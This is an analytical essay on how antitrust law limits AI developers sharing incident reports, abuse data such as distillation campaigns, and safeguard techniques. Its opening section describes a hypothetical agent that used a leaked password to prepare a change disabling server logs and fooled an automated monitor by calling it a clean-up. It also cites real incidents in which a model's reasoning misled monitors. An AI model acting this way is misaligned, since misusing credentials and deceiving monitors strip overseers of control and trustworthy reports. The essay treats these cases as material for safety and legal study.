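A competitor could learn from this that a new coding model is nearly ready, that a particular bank will try it in April and that the company gives its agents about 1,000 tasks a day. The bank's name and the April date would be the most useful, because the competitor could make the bank an offer in March. The team could send other developers this version instead:

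More than ten hours into an internal coding task, an AI agent found a password that an engineer had left in a test file. It used the password to prepare a change that would have switched off activity logs on working servers, because logging slowed the software down. An automated monitor approved the change after reading the agent's explanation, in which the agent called it a clean-up, but a human reviewer rejected it. Similar attempts occurred in about one task in 10,000, though this estimate is based on very few cases. Monitors should examine an agent's actions before its explanation, and developers should check for this behaviour again whenever they start using a new model.

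The phrase "more than ten hours" reveals little, since Anthropic has already published that the runs in its four incidents lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours. Recipients need to know the duration because a test that stops after an hour might never produce the behaviour. If they guess who sent the warning by comparing it with others from the same few members, they learn only that the sender gives its agents long tasks.

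The trimmed version no longer says that Heron 1 had made no such attempts. This omission matters because the behaviour may appear only in more capable models. A recipient might test its current model, find nothing and relax. The advice to check each new model reduces that danger, but the trimmed version doesn't give the reason for the advice.

Recipients also lose the numbers they need to judge the estimate. Three attempts in 31,000 tasks give a rate of about one in 10,000, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about one in 50,000 to one in 3,500. If the sender adds that it found three cases, a competitor can estimate the number of tasks by multiplying three by 10,000. A statistician could work out the count, and so the number of tasks, from the interval alone, because the upper limit is about 14 times the lower limit only when the count is three. The sender can instead say that the rate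 is based on "very few cases", which is vague but enough for recipients to know not to rely on it.

Neither version includes the text that misled the monitor, which other developers could use to test their own monitors. Anthropic found that some of its monitors would have missed the most serious of its four incidents because Mythos 5's reasoning misled them into treating the environment as simulated. It published the transcript of that incident so that others could study it. The developer in this example could attach an extract with the names, dates and details of the bank's software removed.

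An agent that calls the removal of logs a "clean-up" may have deceived its developer to get around monitoring. If this also shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, SB 53 requires the developer to report it to the state even though no harm occurred. A cautious lawyer might therefore also delete the agent's false explanation from the message to competitors, to avoid creating evidence of a reportable incident. The deletion would not reduce the antitrust risk, and recipients would no longer learn why the monitor failed.

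## Can developers share data about abusive customers?

If one AI developer bans a person for asking how to make a nerve agent, they can open an account with another developer within minutes. The second developer will have to discover the problem for itself unless the first one warns it. A useful warning contains misuse intelligence, such as the abuser's account details and methods. Sharing this information is legally difficult because an abuser is also a customer, and competitors should be careful about discussing their customers.

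Information about abusive customers often has little bearing on competition. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers suspected state-sponsored groups, spyware vendors and a network of fake dating apps designed to defraud users. The dating apps don't compete with AI developers. But some companies suspected of abusing American models sell AI models themselves, so a warning about them concerns both a customer and a competitor.

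### What does misuse intelligence contain?

*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, divides the signs of abuse into four groups. Prompt signals are what a user asks for and what the model answers. Identity signals include email addresses, payment cards and API keys, the codes that software uses to log in. Network signals show where a request comes from, and behavioural signals show how an account is used over time.

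These groups suit investigators, but they mix facts about an attacker with facts about a customer relationship. Identity signals, for example, include both a payment card shared by 20 false accounts, which exposes a deception, and the real name of the company behind those accounts, which reveals to competitors who buys from the developer sharing the data.

| Item | What another safety team can do with it | What a competitor could learn about the business |
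|---|---|---|
| Email addresses and account names | Find the same user on its own service | Who the sender's customers are, if the names are real |
| Shared cards and billing addresses | Link accounts that look separate | Little, if the sender leaves out the amounts |
| Network addresses | Look for related traffic | Little, though an address may identify a large reseller |
| Prompts and answers | See what the abuser wants and how safeguards failed | What the customer is building and how well the model serves it |
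| Hashes (short codes computed from the prompts) | Check whether the same text has arrived elsewhere | Almost nothing |
| Behaviour patterns | Build a detector | Little, if the description is general |
| Number of requests | Judge the scale of the abuse | How much the customer uses, and so roughly what it spends |
| Spending, discounts and contract terms | Nothing | What the sender charges a particular customer |

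Developers can leave out the last row without weakening a warning. They can also usually describe volume in words, such as "thousands of nearly identical requests a day".

If the suspicion is wrong, the other items may describe a legitimate customer rather than an attacker. A developer that mistakes a bank's research department for a criminal group and sends the details to its competitors has given them a sales lead. Resellers are also a difficult case. CNAS describes services such as OpenRouter, which pass customers' requests to many different models and can hide the customers' identities from the developers. One abusive user could make a reseller's whole account look suspicious, and a report on that account could reveal how much business the reseller brings the developer.

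### The distillation campaigns of early 2026

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends a strong model many prompts, collects the answers and trains a new model to produce similar ones. The developer can also have the strong model grade the new model's work. Companies often distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute concerns companies that distil a competitor's model without permission.

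Three American developers made accusations of this kind in February 2026. According to CNAS, Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to extract its model's reasoning, but did not identify who was behind it. OpenAI wrote to the House committee on competition with China, repeating an earlier accusation against the Chinese developer DeepSeek. OpenAI also reported that distillers changed their methods as the company improved its defences.

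Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gave the most detail. Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed about 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. The accounts averaged roughly 700 exchanges each. Many honest programmers use a model more than that, so many of the accounts would not have stood out individually.

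Anthropic identified the campaigns by linking accounts. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent identical traffic patterns at coordinated times. Metadata from other requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms and could support Anthropic's conclusions. One network that resold access ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

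The evidence also revealed some of MiniMax's plans. Anthropic detected the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and could see that MiniMax was collecting answers about programming and using software tools. When Anthropic launched a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. If Anthropic had privately shared all this with OpenAI and Google, the three companies would have had advance information about a competitor's product. A developer that shares misuse intelligence therefore has to consider what the intelligence reveals about the suspected abuser's plans as well as its own.

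### What have the companies shared?

Anthropic said in February that it was sharing technical indicators with other AI developers, cloud providers and the authorities. On 6 April, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies were exchanging information through the Frontier Model Forum to detect distillation that broke their terms of service. According to Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, Bloomberg also found that the companies shared only limited information because they were unsure what antitrust guidance allowed.

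*The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, another Washington think tank, warns that companies could face prosecution if their work against distillation led them to share large amounts of user data or other information they use to set prices. The 2014 policy statement on cybersecurity did not cover information that reveals important business details or affects prices.

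Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, told a House subcommittee on 4 June that the information needed to counter distillation was scattered across many companies (transcript in Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*). He said the Forum had taken "a fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and that because of antitrust concerns its members had not discussed how to counter it.

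This is consistent with Bloomberg's report if members were comparing signs of distillation without discussing how to respond. Meserole spoke only for the Forum, so companies may have gone further in direct talks. *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026), his written evidence for the same hearing, adds in a footnote that clearer official guidance on distillation would be especially valuable.

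CNAS published its proposals two days before the hearing. It wants the Justice Department and the FTC to confirm that companies may share account indicators, network origins, behaviour patterns and hashed prompts. The protection would not cover personal information about legitimate users, or commercially sensitive information not directly connected to the threat. CNAS argues that the reasoning of the 2014 statement applies to these signals too, but accepts that they do not fully fit the existing rules. Those rules concern malware and break-ins, whereas distillers use accounts on an ordinary commercial service.

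American security agencies have also advised developers to compare account, payment, network and request data and to share threat intelligence with "infrastructure partners", according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. A payment processor or a hosting company does not compete with an AI developer, so warning it carries less antitrust risk. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft run the largest American cloud services and also build AI models, so a warning to one of their cloud divisions should not reach the people who sell that company's models.

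Even with better sharing, developers would still miss some distillation. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, points out that distillers can buy conversations from third parties, which is harder to stop than a direct attack. The original user may have been an ordinary customer, so there may be no abusive account to report.

### One record in three forms

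Suppose a developer investigates a customer called Larkfield Analytics. In September, Larkfield used 20 billion tokens through 340 accounts and spent $240,000, eight times as much as in August. Of those accounts, 290 had false names, shared four payment cards and connected through two hosting companies in Singapore. Most of their requests used one of three templates for asking the model to solve a programming problem and write out its reasoning.

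The developer could send its competitors the customer's name, usage and spending. If the list price is $15 per million tokens, 20 billion tokens would cost $300,000. Larkfield paid $240,000, so a competitor could work out that Larkfield gets a 20% discount. The competitor would also learn that Larkfield is growing quickly and wants help with programming, which is enough to make Larkfield an offer. The name would do little to help other developers recognize Larkfield, because it would probably use false names with them as well.

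Alternatively, the developer could send only the email addresses, card identifiers and network addresses behind the 290 false accounts. Other developers could search their own records for the same details without learning Larkfield's name, usage or price. The developer should leave out the other 50 accounts unless it has separate evidence against them, since they may belong to real employees doing ordinary work. If a competitor recognised one of those employees, it would learn that the two developers had a customer in common.

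The most cautious option is to send only a hashed pattern. A hash function turns a text into a short code. The same text always produces the same code, but nobody can easily turn the code back into the text. The developer sends the codes for the three templates, and the others compare them with the codes for the prompts they receive. They can investigate a match without learning that Larkfield exists.

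CNAS bases its proposal for a shared database on the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, whose members exchange hashes of terrorist material so that they can remove it quickly. This works well for identical files. Prompts are harder to match, because changing one word produces a completely different hash, and Anthropic found that distillers sent many variations of the same prompt. Developers could remove the parts that vary before computing the hash. They could also use similarity hashes, which are similar for similar texts but may reveal more about the wording.

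A match doesn't prove abuse either. A popular coding tool might add the same instructions to every request, so thousands of honest users would match. Recipients would need to look for other signs, such as hundreds of accounts that share a few payment cards.

Hashing provides less protection for account details. IPv4, the older but still common type of internet address, allows only about 4.3 billion addresses, so a computer can hash them all and see which one matches a given hash. A competitor can also hash its own customers' email addresses and compare the results with a list it receives. If a developer shared hashes for all its customers, the competitor could identify every customer the two companies had in common. The developer should therefore share hashes only for accounts it has good reason to think are fraudulent.

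Privacy law gives developers another reason to prefer hashes to full prompts. The US Stored Communications Act restricts what providers may disclose about their customers' communications and is stricter about content than about account records. It has an exception for protecting a provider's rights or property, but CNAS describes its application to industry-wide sharing as unsettled.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Privacy Notice* says that most of the information members share is technical and does not relate to individuals. In limited circumstances, the shared information may include online identifiers, prompts, outputs and timestamps connected with suspected misuse. Members may therefore share some of the content that CNAS would hash. The notice does not list spending or contract terms, but it covers only personal data, so the omission does not prove that members never share such facts about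 companies. Like the Forum's agreement, the notice limits the use of shared data to AI safety and security.

### Is the aim safety or protection from competitors?

The Frontier Model Forum's February brief, *Adversarial Distillation*, presents distillation as a safety problem, warning that malicious actors may copy a model's abilities without its safety measures. The danger grows if the developer of the copy lets anyone download it, because users can then run it without a commercial service's filters.

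It is harder to show how much distillation adds to this danger. Meserole told the subcommittee that the American lead had shrunk from 12–18 months to about 4–6, and thought distillation was part of the reason, but Chinese developers might have caught up in other ways. CNAS concedes that a proper test would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, and outside researchers have neither the model nor the data. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, points out that DeepSeek makes some of China's most powerful models, although Anthropic attributed only about 1% of the exchanges to it, far fewer than to the others.

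The commercial motive is easier to establish. FDD notes that many leading Chinese models cost less than American ones or are free to run. Toner (2026) told a Senate committee that people largely accept distillation by researchers who are not building models that compete with the original developer's. So whether a developer treats distillation as abuse can depend on whether it creates a competitor. American companies also use distillation. Sokhansanj cites Elon Musk's testimony in a lawsuit against OpenAI that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent and that AI companies generally distil one another's models.

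The companies probably have both aims. Their motives matter little when they share a hashed template, which reveals almost nothing about the market, but matter much more when they choose whom to report. Companies that exchange evidence of false identities, stolen cards and attempts to evade bans can apply the same standard to a criminal gang, a Chinese laboratory and an American start-up. But a shared list of customers suspected of training rival models is a list of competitors. Sokhansanj wants policy to target fraudulent access and warns against measures that mainly protect AI companies' commercial interests.

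### May competitors warn each other about fraud?

American courts have accepted some exchanges of information about abusive customers for a century. The leading case is *Cement Manufacturers Protective Association v. United States* (1925). Cement makers used to promise a builder all the cement for a job at a fixed price. By custom, the builder could cancel if the market price fell, but the maker had to deliver if it rose. Some builders abused this by signing contracts with several makers for the same job. If the price rose, a builder that needed 10,000 barrels could claim 10,000 from each of three makers at the old price and use the extra 20,000 elsewhere.

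The makers' trade association collected details of these contracts and sent people to check how much cement each job needed. Members could then refuse to deliver cement they did not owe. The association also circulated the names of customers with overdue accounts and the amounts involved. The government argued that these and other exchanges helped the makers restrict competition and keep prices uniform.

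The Supreme Court ruled for the cement makers, holding that competitors did not unlawfully restrain trade by gathering and sharing information to prevent fraud. The makers also shared information about overdue accounts, but the government had not shown that they had agreed on who should receive credit. Each maker used the information to decide for itself.

Later courts kept both parts of this reasoning. When the Supreme Court ruled against the box makers in *Container Corporation*, it distinguished the cement case because the cement makers had been protecting their legal rights against fraud. In *Michelman v. Clark-Schwebel Fiber Glass* (1976), a federal appeals court allowed suppliers to exchange information about a customer's credit, as long as each supplier decided for itself what to do.

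In *Burtch v. Milberg Factors* (2011), companies that financed clothing suppliers regularly discussed the credit of a discount retailer, Factory 2-U. The retailer's bankruptcy trustee accused the companies of agreeing to restrict its credit. Another appeals court rejected the claim, partly because the companies had made different decisions at different times.

A distiller that spreads its requests across fraudulent accounts with several developers may look like an ordinary customer to each of them. The cement contracts posed a similar problem. Each cement maker saw one plausible order, and the fraud became obvious only when the makers compared their records.

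The comparison with the cement case is weaker when a customer uses its real name and pays its bills but trains a competing model in breach of the terms of service. The builders were using deception to get surplus cement that the manufacturers had no duty to deliver. They also did not make cement, so stopping their fraud did not weaken a competitor. Sokhansanj argues that distillation itself is not theft, because copyright does not protect a model's ordinary outputs and trade secret law is very unlikely to. Using a false identity or trying to get around a ban is more likely to break the law.

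European law sets out more specific conditions. In *Asnef-Equifax* (2006), the EU's Court of Justice considered a register that would let Spanish lenders check whether borrowers had repaid their debts. The Court held that such a register does not in principle restrict competition if the market is not highly concentrated, the lenders cannot identify one another from it, and all lenders can join on equal terms.

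The Frontier Model Forum could struggle to meet these conditions because frontier AI has few leading firms and the Forum shares information only with its members. A neutral database of hashes could at least hide who supplied each entry. The Forum could also let other developers use the database without giving them access to its other exchanges. Failing to meet the Court's conditions would not make the exchange illegal, but the Forum would need a fuller analysis of the exchange's effects.

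### When does a warning become a boycott?

A developer that receives a warning about an account can normally investigate and close it lawfully, because businesses are generally free to choose their customers. But if developers agree in advance to ban any customer that one of them bans, they give up that independent choice. Antitrust lawyers call this kind of joint refusal to deal a boycott. The customer loses every supplier because of one company's accusation.

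The Supreme Court does not treat every boycott as per se illegal. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), a purchasing cooperative expelled an office-supply retailer without a hearing. The Court declined to presume the expulsion illegal unless the cooperative had market power or controlled something retailers needed to compete. The leading AI developers are more exposed to such a claim because together they control access to the best models. A company that sells a coding assistant built on those models might not survive if they all refused to serve it. The developers could reply that the company can use a downloadable model, but such a model may not be good enough for its customers.

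A 1941 case is closer to a joint ban on distillers. Members of the Fashion Originators' Guild of America designed dresses that other manufacturers copied and sold more cheaply. Neither copyright nor patent law protected the designs. Members refused to sell to shops that stocked the copies, and the Guild sent inspectors into shops to look for them. The Supreme Court upheld an order against the boycott. It added that the manufacturers would not have been justified in combining to stop the copying even if it had been unlawful.

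AI developers could argue that a copied model, unlike a copied dress, could help someone attack a power station, and that they are responding to fraud as well as imitation. Although these differences are real, a joint ban on everyone who trains a competing model would have much the same purpose as the Guild's boycott. A shared list of fraudulent payment cards would be easier to defend, especially if each developer decided for itself whether to accept a customer.

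CNAS wants resellers such as OpenRouter to join an industry exchange about distillation, and notes that they have reason to cooperate because they depend on access to American models. If the developers jointly threatened to cut off resellers that would not cooperate, they would be using that dependence to apply the kind of pressure the Guild put on shops. Customers would also suffer, because these services help them send each request to the model with the best price or performance.

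An agreement can violate antitrust law even if it excludes nobody. In *Catalano v. Target Sales* (1980), beer wholesalers agreed to stop giving retailers short-term credit. The Supreme Court held the agreement per se illegal because credit terms are part of the price. AI developers might similarly want to end free trials, which fraudsters can exploit by opening many accounts. Each developer can end its own trials, but if developers agreed to end them together, honest customers would lose a discount.

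Developers may be slightly safer under antitrust law because the best-known suspects are abroad. The Foreign Trade Antitrust Improvements Act of 1982 puts much export trade outside the Sherman Act unless the conduct has a direct, substantial and reasonably foreseeable effect on American commerce. Anthropic already refuses to sell Claude commercially in China, citing national security, and needs no agreement with anyone to do so. If developers jointly refused to serve Chinese laboratories, however, those laboratories' models might improve more slowly, which could affect Americans who use them, so the Act's protection is uncertain.

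Some proposals against distillation go beyond refusing particular customers. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* discusses limiting a new model to trusted partners at first, so that distillers cannot reach it. If several companies have similar models, this works only if all of them restrict access, and a court might treat their coordination as an agreement to restrict output. A bill introduced in July would protect some coordination of this kind, but a one-page summary from Sen. Adam Schiff's office, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), appears to list boycotts among the conduct the bill would not protect.

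Under existing law, developers can reduce antitrust risk by sending evidence without recommending a ban. Each recipient should check its own records, apply its own policy and let the customer contest the decision. It can tell the sender that it has seen the same pattern, which helps the sender judge whether its suspicion was right. It should be more careful about reporting that it has closed the accounts, because regular reports of closures would let the companies check whether they were all enforcing the same bans.

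## Are safeguard techniques competitively sensitive?

Safeguards include classifiers that block dangerous requests, training models to refuse them, and monitoring what AI agents do. A better safeguard works against everyone who tries the same trick, and other developers could often use it too, whereas banning an abusive customer stops one person, who may come back under another name.

The simplest argument for sharing these techniques is that their content is technical, not commercial. A description of how a classifier recognises questions about nerve agents contains no price, customer name or sales forecast. Developers have published many of their methods, and Meta has let anyone download Llama Guard, a classifier for harmful requests and answers, since 2023. American and European authorities have also shown little concern about technical information that doesn't reveal a firm's commercial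 plans.

Sharing safeguard techniques helps most where safeguards are weakest. Someone who wants help with a weapon needs only one model to comply. If four developers stop 99% of such requests and a fifth stops 60%, a persistent attacker will end up using the fifth developer's model. Further progress by the other four will make little difference until the fifth catches up.

Abbott (2026), in *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors*, adds an economic argument for joint work on safeguards. If a model helps someone attack a hospital, most of the harm falls on people who are neither the developer nor its customers, so a developer that looks only at its own profits will spend too little on prevention. Joint work can correct this. Abbott, a former general counsel of the FTC, wants the US antitrust agencies to say they ordinarily will not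 challenge such work, as long as safety is not a pretext for a cartel or for shutting out rivals.

### Do developers compete on safety?

The main argument against sharing safeguard techniques is that a safeguard can be a selling point. A bank that lets an AI agent handle payments will pay more for one that criminals can't easily trick, and will avoid one that keeps refusing harmless requests. Antitrust law protects competition over quality as well as price, so developers could harm customers without raising prices if they stopped competing to make their models harder to trick or less likely to refuse harmless requests.

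Customers care much less about harm to other people. Few companies would pay extra for a writing assistant because it is worse at explaining how to culture a virus. Developers still have reasons to prevent such harm, including lawsuits, bad publicity, their employees' views and the prospect of regulation. But these pressures are weaker than the threat of losing a sale, and a developer may feel them less if it knows its rivals are doing no better.

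A comparison of safeguards can help or harm competition, depending on who sees it. Suppose three developers' safeguards let through 1%, 3% and 4% of attacks. If an outside tester publishes those figures, customers and regulators can ask the two weaker developers why they have not matched the strongest. If the developers exchange the figures privately, the strongest learns that it is well ahead and can move its engineers to other work. The weakest might improve out of embarrassment, but outsiders would not know if it did not.

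A technique can also reveal something about the product it protects. A monitor that reads a model's internal calculations has to fit the model's structure, so its code may show how many layers the model has and how large they are. A new safeguard against fraudulent purchases suggests that the developer is about to let its agents spend money. A competitor could infer that plan from an engineer's request for advice on the safeguard, even if the engineer never mentions a product.

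### What does each kind of technique reveal?

**Known attacks and test prompts** reveal the least. A collection of jailbreaks shows a competitor where the sender's model was weak, but the sender can usually fix the flaws before sharing it. The Frontier Model Forum plans to give the wider safety community some tools that are too dangerous to publish, and attack collections would be obvious candidates. Sharing them might tempt a developer to leave the search for new attacks to others, but only to a limited extent, because each developer still has to find the attacks that work only on its own model. A greater practical problem is that a developer may train its model on the shared test prompts, which raises the model's score without making it much safer. Testers therefore need to withhold some prompts.

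Trained classifiers reveal more, because a competitor that receives a working copy can send it thousands of requests and map which subjects the sender blocks and how strictly. If the sender built the classifier from one of its own language models, the copy may also reveal something about that model's design.

Having every developer use the same classifier also creates a safety risk. Suppose each developer has its own classifier that misses 5% of attacks, and the classifiers' mistakes are unrelated. An attack that gets past one would then have a 5% chance of getting past the next. If the developers all use the same classifier, an attack that gets past it at one developer gets past it at all of them. Real classifiers make similar mistakes, so having separate ones helps less than this example suggests, but sharing one removes the benefit completely. Developers can preserve some variety by sharing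 examples of dangerous requests and training their own classifiers on them, which also leaves each with a reason to build a better one.

**Training methods** are the most valuable to a competitor. A developer explaining how it taught a model to refuse dangerous requests without refusing harmless ones may have to describe its training data, how it graded the model's answers and at what stage it did so. The same method may make the model better at following instructions generally, which customers pay for. Much of this material is trade secrets, but the antitrust concern is that a developer will invest less in a method if its competitors get it at once. Suppose a method costs $10 million to develop and would bring in $15 million of extra profit during a year's lead. A developer that looks only at profit will fund it. If the developer has to share the method immediately and expects only $4 million,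 it won't fund the work unless it gets something of similar value from the others.

**Monitoring designs** vary in how much they reveal about a developer's business. A general lesson, such as checking an agent's actions before reading its explanation, reveals almost nothing. A full design may show which tools the developer's agents use, what they work on and which of their activities are unmonitored. Customers rarely see how a developer monitors its own internal agents, so developers compete little on this and sharing it would do little to weaken competition. But some customers buy monitoring as part of a product, so developers should be more careful with designs they plan to sell.

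**Unfinished research** shows competitors where a developer is heading. Reports of failed experiments save competitors time and reveal which approaches the developer has given up. Regular progress reports are riskier, because a developer that learns its closest competitor is at least a year from a solution has less reason to hurry. A joint research project, which some American law treats more leniently, can produce a safeguard that none of the participants would have built alone. Separate teams that only share progress updates improve safety much less and learn more about one another's pace.

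American antitrust enforcers based a case on this concern about pace more than fifty years ago, when they accused the car industry of slowing efforts to reduce smog.

### The American smog case

In January 1969, the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, the Automobile Manufacturers Association, claiming that they had worked together to delay devices to reduce exhaust fumes. Time's *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy* reported that the federal government had itself encouraged the carmakers to collaborate on these devices.

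The Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association* (1981), an appeal ruling from a later stage of the case, sets out the allegations. Since at least 1953, the complaint said, the companies had agreed not to compete in developing pollution controls. They had also agreed to:

- assess patents offered by outsiders jointly, and insist that if one of them got a licence, the others could have equally good terms;
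- install new devices only on a date they had all accepted, which they then agreed to postpone on three occasions;
- limit publicity about their research.

On 29 October 1969, the US District Court for the Central District of California approved the settlement in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* as a consent decree, a court order whose terms both sides accept. The carmakers admitted nothing, and the government never had to prove its case. According to the court's opinion, a grand jury had investigated for eighteen months without issuing an indictment, and the parties had negotiated for eight months. Several states and cities tried to block the deal because they wanted a trial and a verdict they could use in their own claims for damages.

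The decree barred the companies from agreeing to exchange "restricted information" about pollution controls. As the Ninth Circuit quotes it, the definition covered unpublished information that companies usually treat as confidential, if it concerned applied research or the development, manufacture, sale or installation of the devices. It expressly included trade secrets, unpublished company policy and technical information for improving a device or making it more cheaply.

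The definition left out three kinds of information, which companies could still exchange. The first was basic research into the causes and effects of emissions and theories of how to control them. The second was information that mainly concerned methods and equipment for testing devices. The third was what they needed to test advanced production prototypes, and the results, as long as they used the information only for that purpose. Companies could also share anything a company had published without restriction, including a paper it had given at a scientific meeting open to people from outside the industry.

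In defending the ban, the government accepted that most drivers would not pay more for a cleaner car, so carmakers had little reason to compete for customers on pollution. But it argued that a company that made a breakthrough could persuade regulators to adopt a standard its rivals could not meet, and then charge them for its patents. Each company therefore had to keep working in case another got there first. If they all knew each other's progress, they could slow down to the pace of the industry "laggard".

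For the same reason, the decree barred the companies from making joint statements to a regulator about whether they could meet a standard, or how soon, without the agency's written permission. Regulators relied on the industry's own estimates of what was possible, and with separate answers they had a chance to notice if one company could do more than the others.

The trade association's papers show why the government might have worried. The same court's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982) required the association to give the federal environmental agency the technical reports that its members had prepared or exchanged in the two years before the decree. The list of reports includes procedures for measuring nitric oxide, which the exception for testing would have covered. It also shows that on 17 December 1968 all four carmakers presented papers on their emission controls for 1970 to an association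 panel. Any unpublished plans in those papers would probably have counted as restricted information.

The bans on information exchange and joint statements were to last ten years unless the government asked for more time, which it did in 1978. A judge refused the request in 1979, partly because the energy crisis had made fuel efficiency more urgent and research had become expensive. The judge also noted that the Justice Department had approved a deal in which General Motors would give Chrysler two prototype emission control systems and the help of its engineers. The Ninth Circuit sent the case back in 1981 because the judge had not examined what the parties meant when they agreed to the time limit. It took no position on the government's theory about laggards.

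The Justice Department and the carmakers then agreed to let the ban lapse. The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, objected, and in *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc.* (1981) the judge set the deal aside because the department had skipped the required public procedure. The final version, from November 1982, dropped the ban on exchanging information and allowed lawful joint research. For another five years, it prohibited agreements to delay installing devices or otherwise restrict each company's choice of installation date.

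The case therefore offers only limited support for treating safeguard techniques as sensitive. The ban came from a consent decree, which can prohibit otherwise lawful conduct to end an alleged conspiracy, so it did not set a rule for other industries. Private lawsuits did not test the theory either. The Environmental Law Reporter's *In Re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1976) explains that courts dismissed claims by 22 states and others because antitrust law did not provide the remedies they wanted, such as fitting pollution controls to old cars.

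### The European exhaust-cleaning case

The European Commission had stronger evidence when it decided a similar case in 2021, because the companies confessed. Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche, had held regular technical meetings about a system that injects a liquid called AdBlue into diesel exhaust to remove nitrogen oxides, which pollute the air. Using more AdBlue can clean the exhaust better, but the car then needs a larger tank or more frequent refills.

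From June 2009 to October 2014, the companies coordinated the size of these tanks and how far a car should travel between refills. They also reached a common understanding of how much AdBlue an average car would use, and exchanged sensitive information on all three points. The Commission objected because the companies had the technology to clean exhaust better than the law required, and coordinating tank sizes and ranges removed their uncertainty about whether any of them would exceed the legal requirement. Its press release is reproduced in *Antitrust* by EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce.

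The Commission treated this as a restriction by object, so it did not have to show that the cars were dirtier as a result. Article 101 expressly mentions agreements that limit technical development. The Commission had never before punished a cartel for this without any price fixing or division of customers, so it reduced the fines by 20%. Volkswagen was fined about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million because it had revealed the cartel. AI developers that did something similar now probably could not expect the same discount for novelty.

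BMW accepted the settlement but disputed that its customers had suffered. In the company's press release, *Antitrust investigation against automotive manufacturers*, Rebstock admits to "excessive transparency" about tanks, ranges and consumption. The release says that the talks were meant to get oil companies to build a convenient network of AdBlue pumps, that the meetings were not secret, and that BMW gave its cars much larger tanks than the working groups had agreed. If so, the talks may have had little effect on BMW's own cars. But that would not have made the talks lawful, and BMW's competitors had still learned what to expect of one another.

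The companies had also cooperated on many other things. In a letter in *Case AT.40178* (2021), the European Commission's competition department told them which of these it saw no reason to pursue, and why. The letter gives officials' views rather than a formal decision, but it is unusually specific. The last column of this table lists possible AI equivalents, on which no authority has ruled.

| What the carmakers did together | Why officials did not object | A possible AI equivalent |
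|---|---|---|
| Developed a software platform for dosing AdBlue | Each company adapted it to its own models, and the platform did not limit cleaning | A shared classifier that each developer adjusts |
| Focused joint work on liquid systems | Each could develop and sell other technologies | Joint research on one type of monitor |
| Standardised the filler neck | Drivers could use any bottle or pump | A common format for reporting jailbreaks |
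| Set minimum quality requirements for parts | Each could demand more, and the requirements did not limit the system's effectiveness | Minimum quality checks for test data |
| Discussed when to warn drivers to refill | Customers were unlikely to choose a car for this | A standard notice that a safeguard has blocked a request |
| Discussed a supply network for AdBlue | They could share demand data only as anonymous totals | An estimate of the industry's total need for outside testers |
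| Prepared a common position on new laws | They could use it only to influence legislation | A joint submission on a safety bill |

### How to do better and how far to go

The car cases suggest that developers take much less risk by sharing ways to improve a safeguard than by agreeing on how good it will be. The European carmakers could develop dosing software together but not agree on tank sizes that limited how much AdBlue a car would use. In the American case, the ban on agreeing when to install devices outlasted the ban on exchanging technical information.

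The distinction could apply to an AI classifier that scores each request by how dangerous it looks. The developer blocks every request that scores above a threshold. Of a million requests, 100 might be truly dangerous. With a high threshold, the classifier might stop 80 of these and block 500 harmless requests. With a lower threshold, it might stop 95 but block 5,000 harmless requests. The lower threshold therefore stops 15 additional dangerous requests and blocks 4,500 additional harmless ones, or 300 harmless requests for each dangerous one.

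Developers can share the classifier and these test results and still compete over the threshold. One might choose the high threshold to please chemists and security researchers, while another chooses the low one to reassure schools. If they all agreed to use the same threshold, customers would lose an option they might care about, either the safer service or the one that suits chemists better.

Like the carmakers' requirements for parts, an agreement that sets only a minimum leaves companies free to do better. But the Commission's officials also relied on the fact that those requirements did not determine how well the whole system cleaned the exhaust. A promise that every AI developer will stop at least 80% of dangerous requests concerns the result itself, so it goes further than anything in the letter. Unlike the agreement on tanks, this promise could make products safer, which matters when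 a court or authority weighs its benefits.

Developers should also be careful about telling each other how much harm they will accept, even if they make no agreement. A developer might be deciding whether to spend another two months on a model that gives dangerous help in 2% of attacks. If its competitors privately say they will release their models at 3%, it knows that nobody is likely to embarrass it by doing much better, and it may skip the extra work. Knowing the 3% figure doesn't help it build a better safeguard. Under EU law, a developer that receives such a figure and stays in the market may have to show that it ignored the figure.

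The same applies to who will adopt a method and when. Engineers can discuss whether a monitor works and what it needs to run. But if one adds that their company won't install it before the autumn, competitors learn that they can wait too. Developers may have a good reason to want their rivals to adopt a safeguard at the same time, because one that slows a product down can drive customers to rivals that don't use it. Joint adoption would remove that disadvantage and could make everyone safer, but it would also put developers in the position of the American carmakers, who allegedly agreed on installation dates and then postponed them. Developers that want a common deadline can ask lawmakers to set one.

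Developers should also be willing to answer regulators separately. If all the leading developers jointly told a government that nobody could reduce successful attacks below 2%, the government could not easily discover that one of them had already reached 1%.

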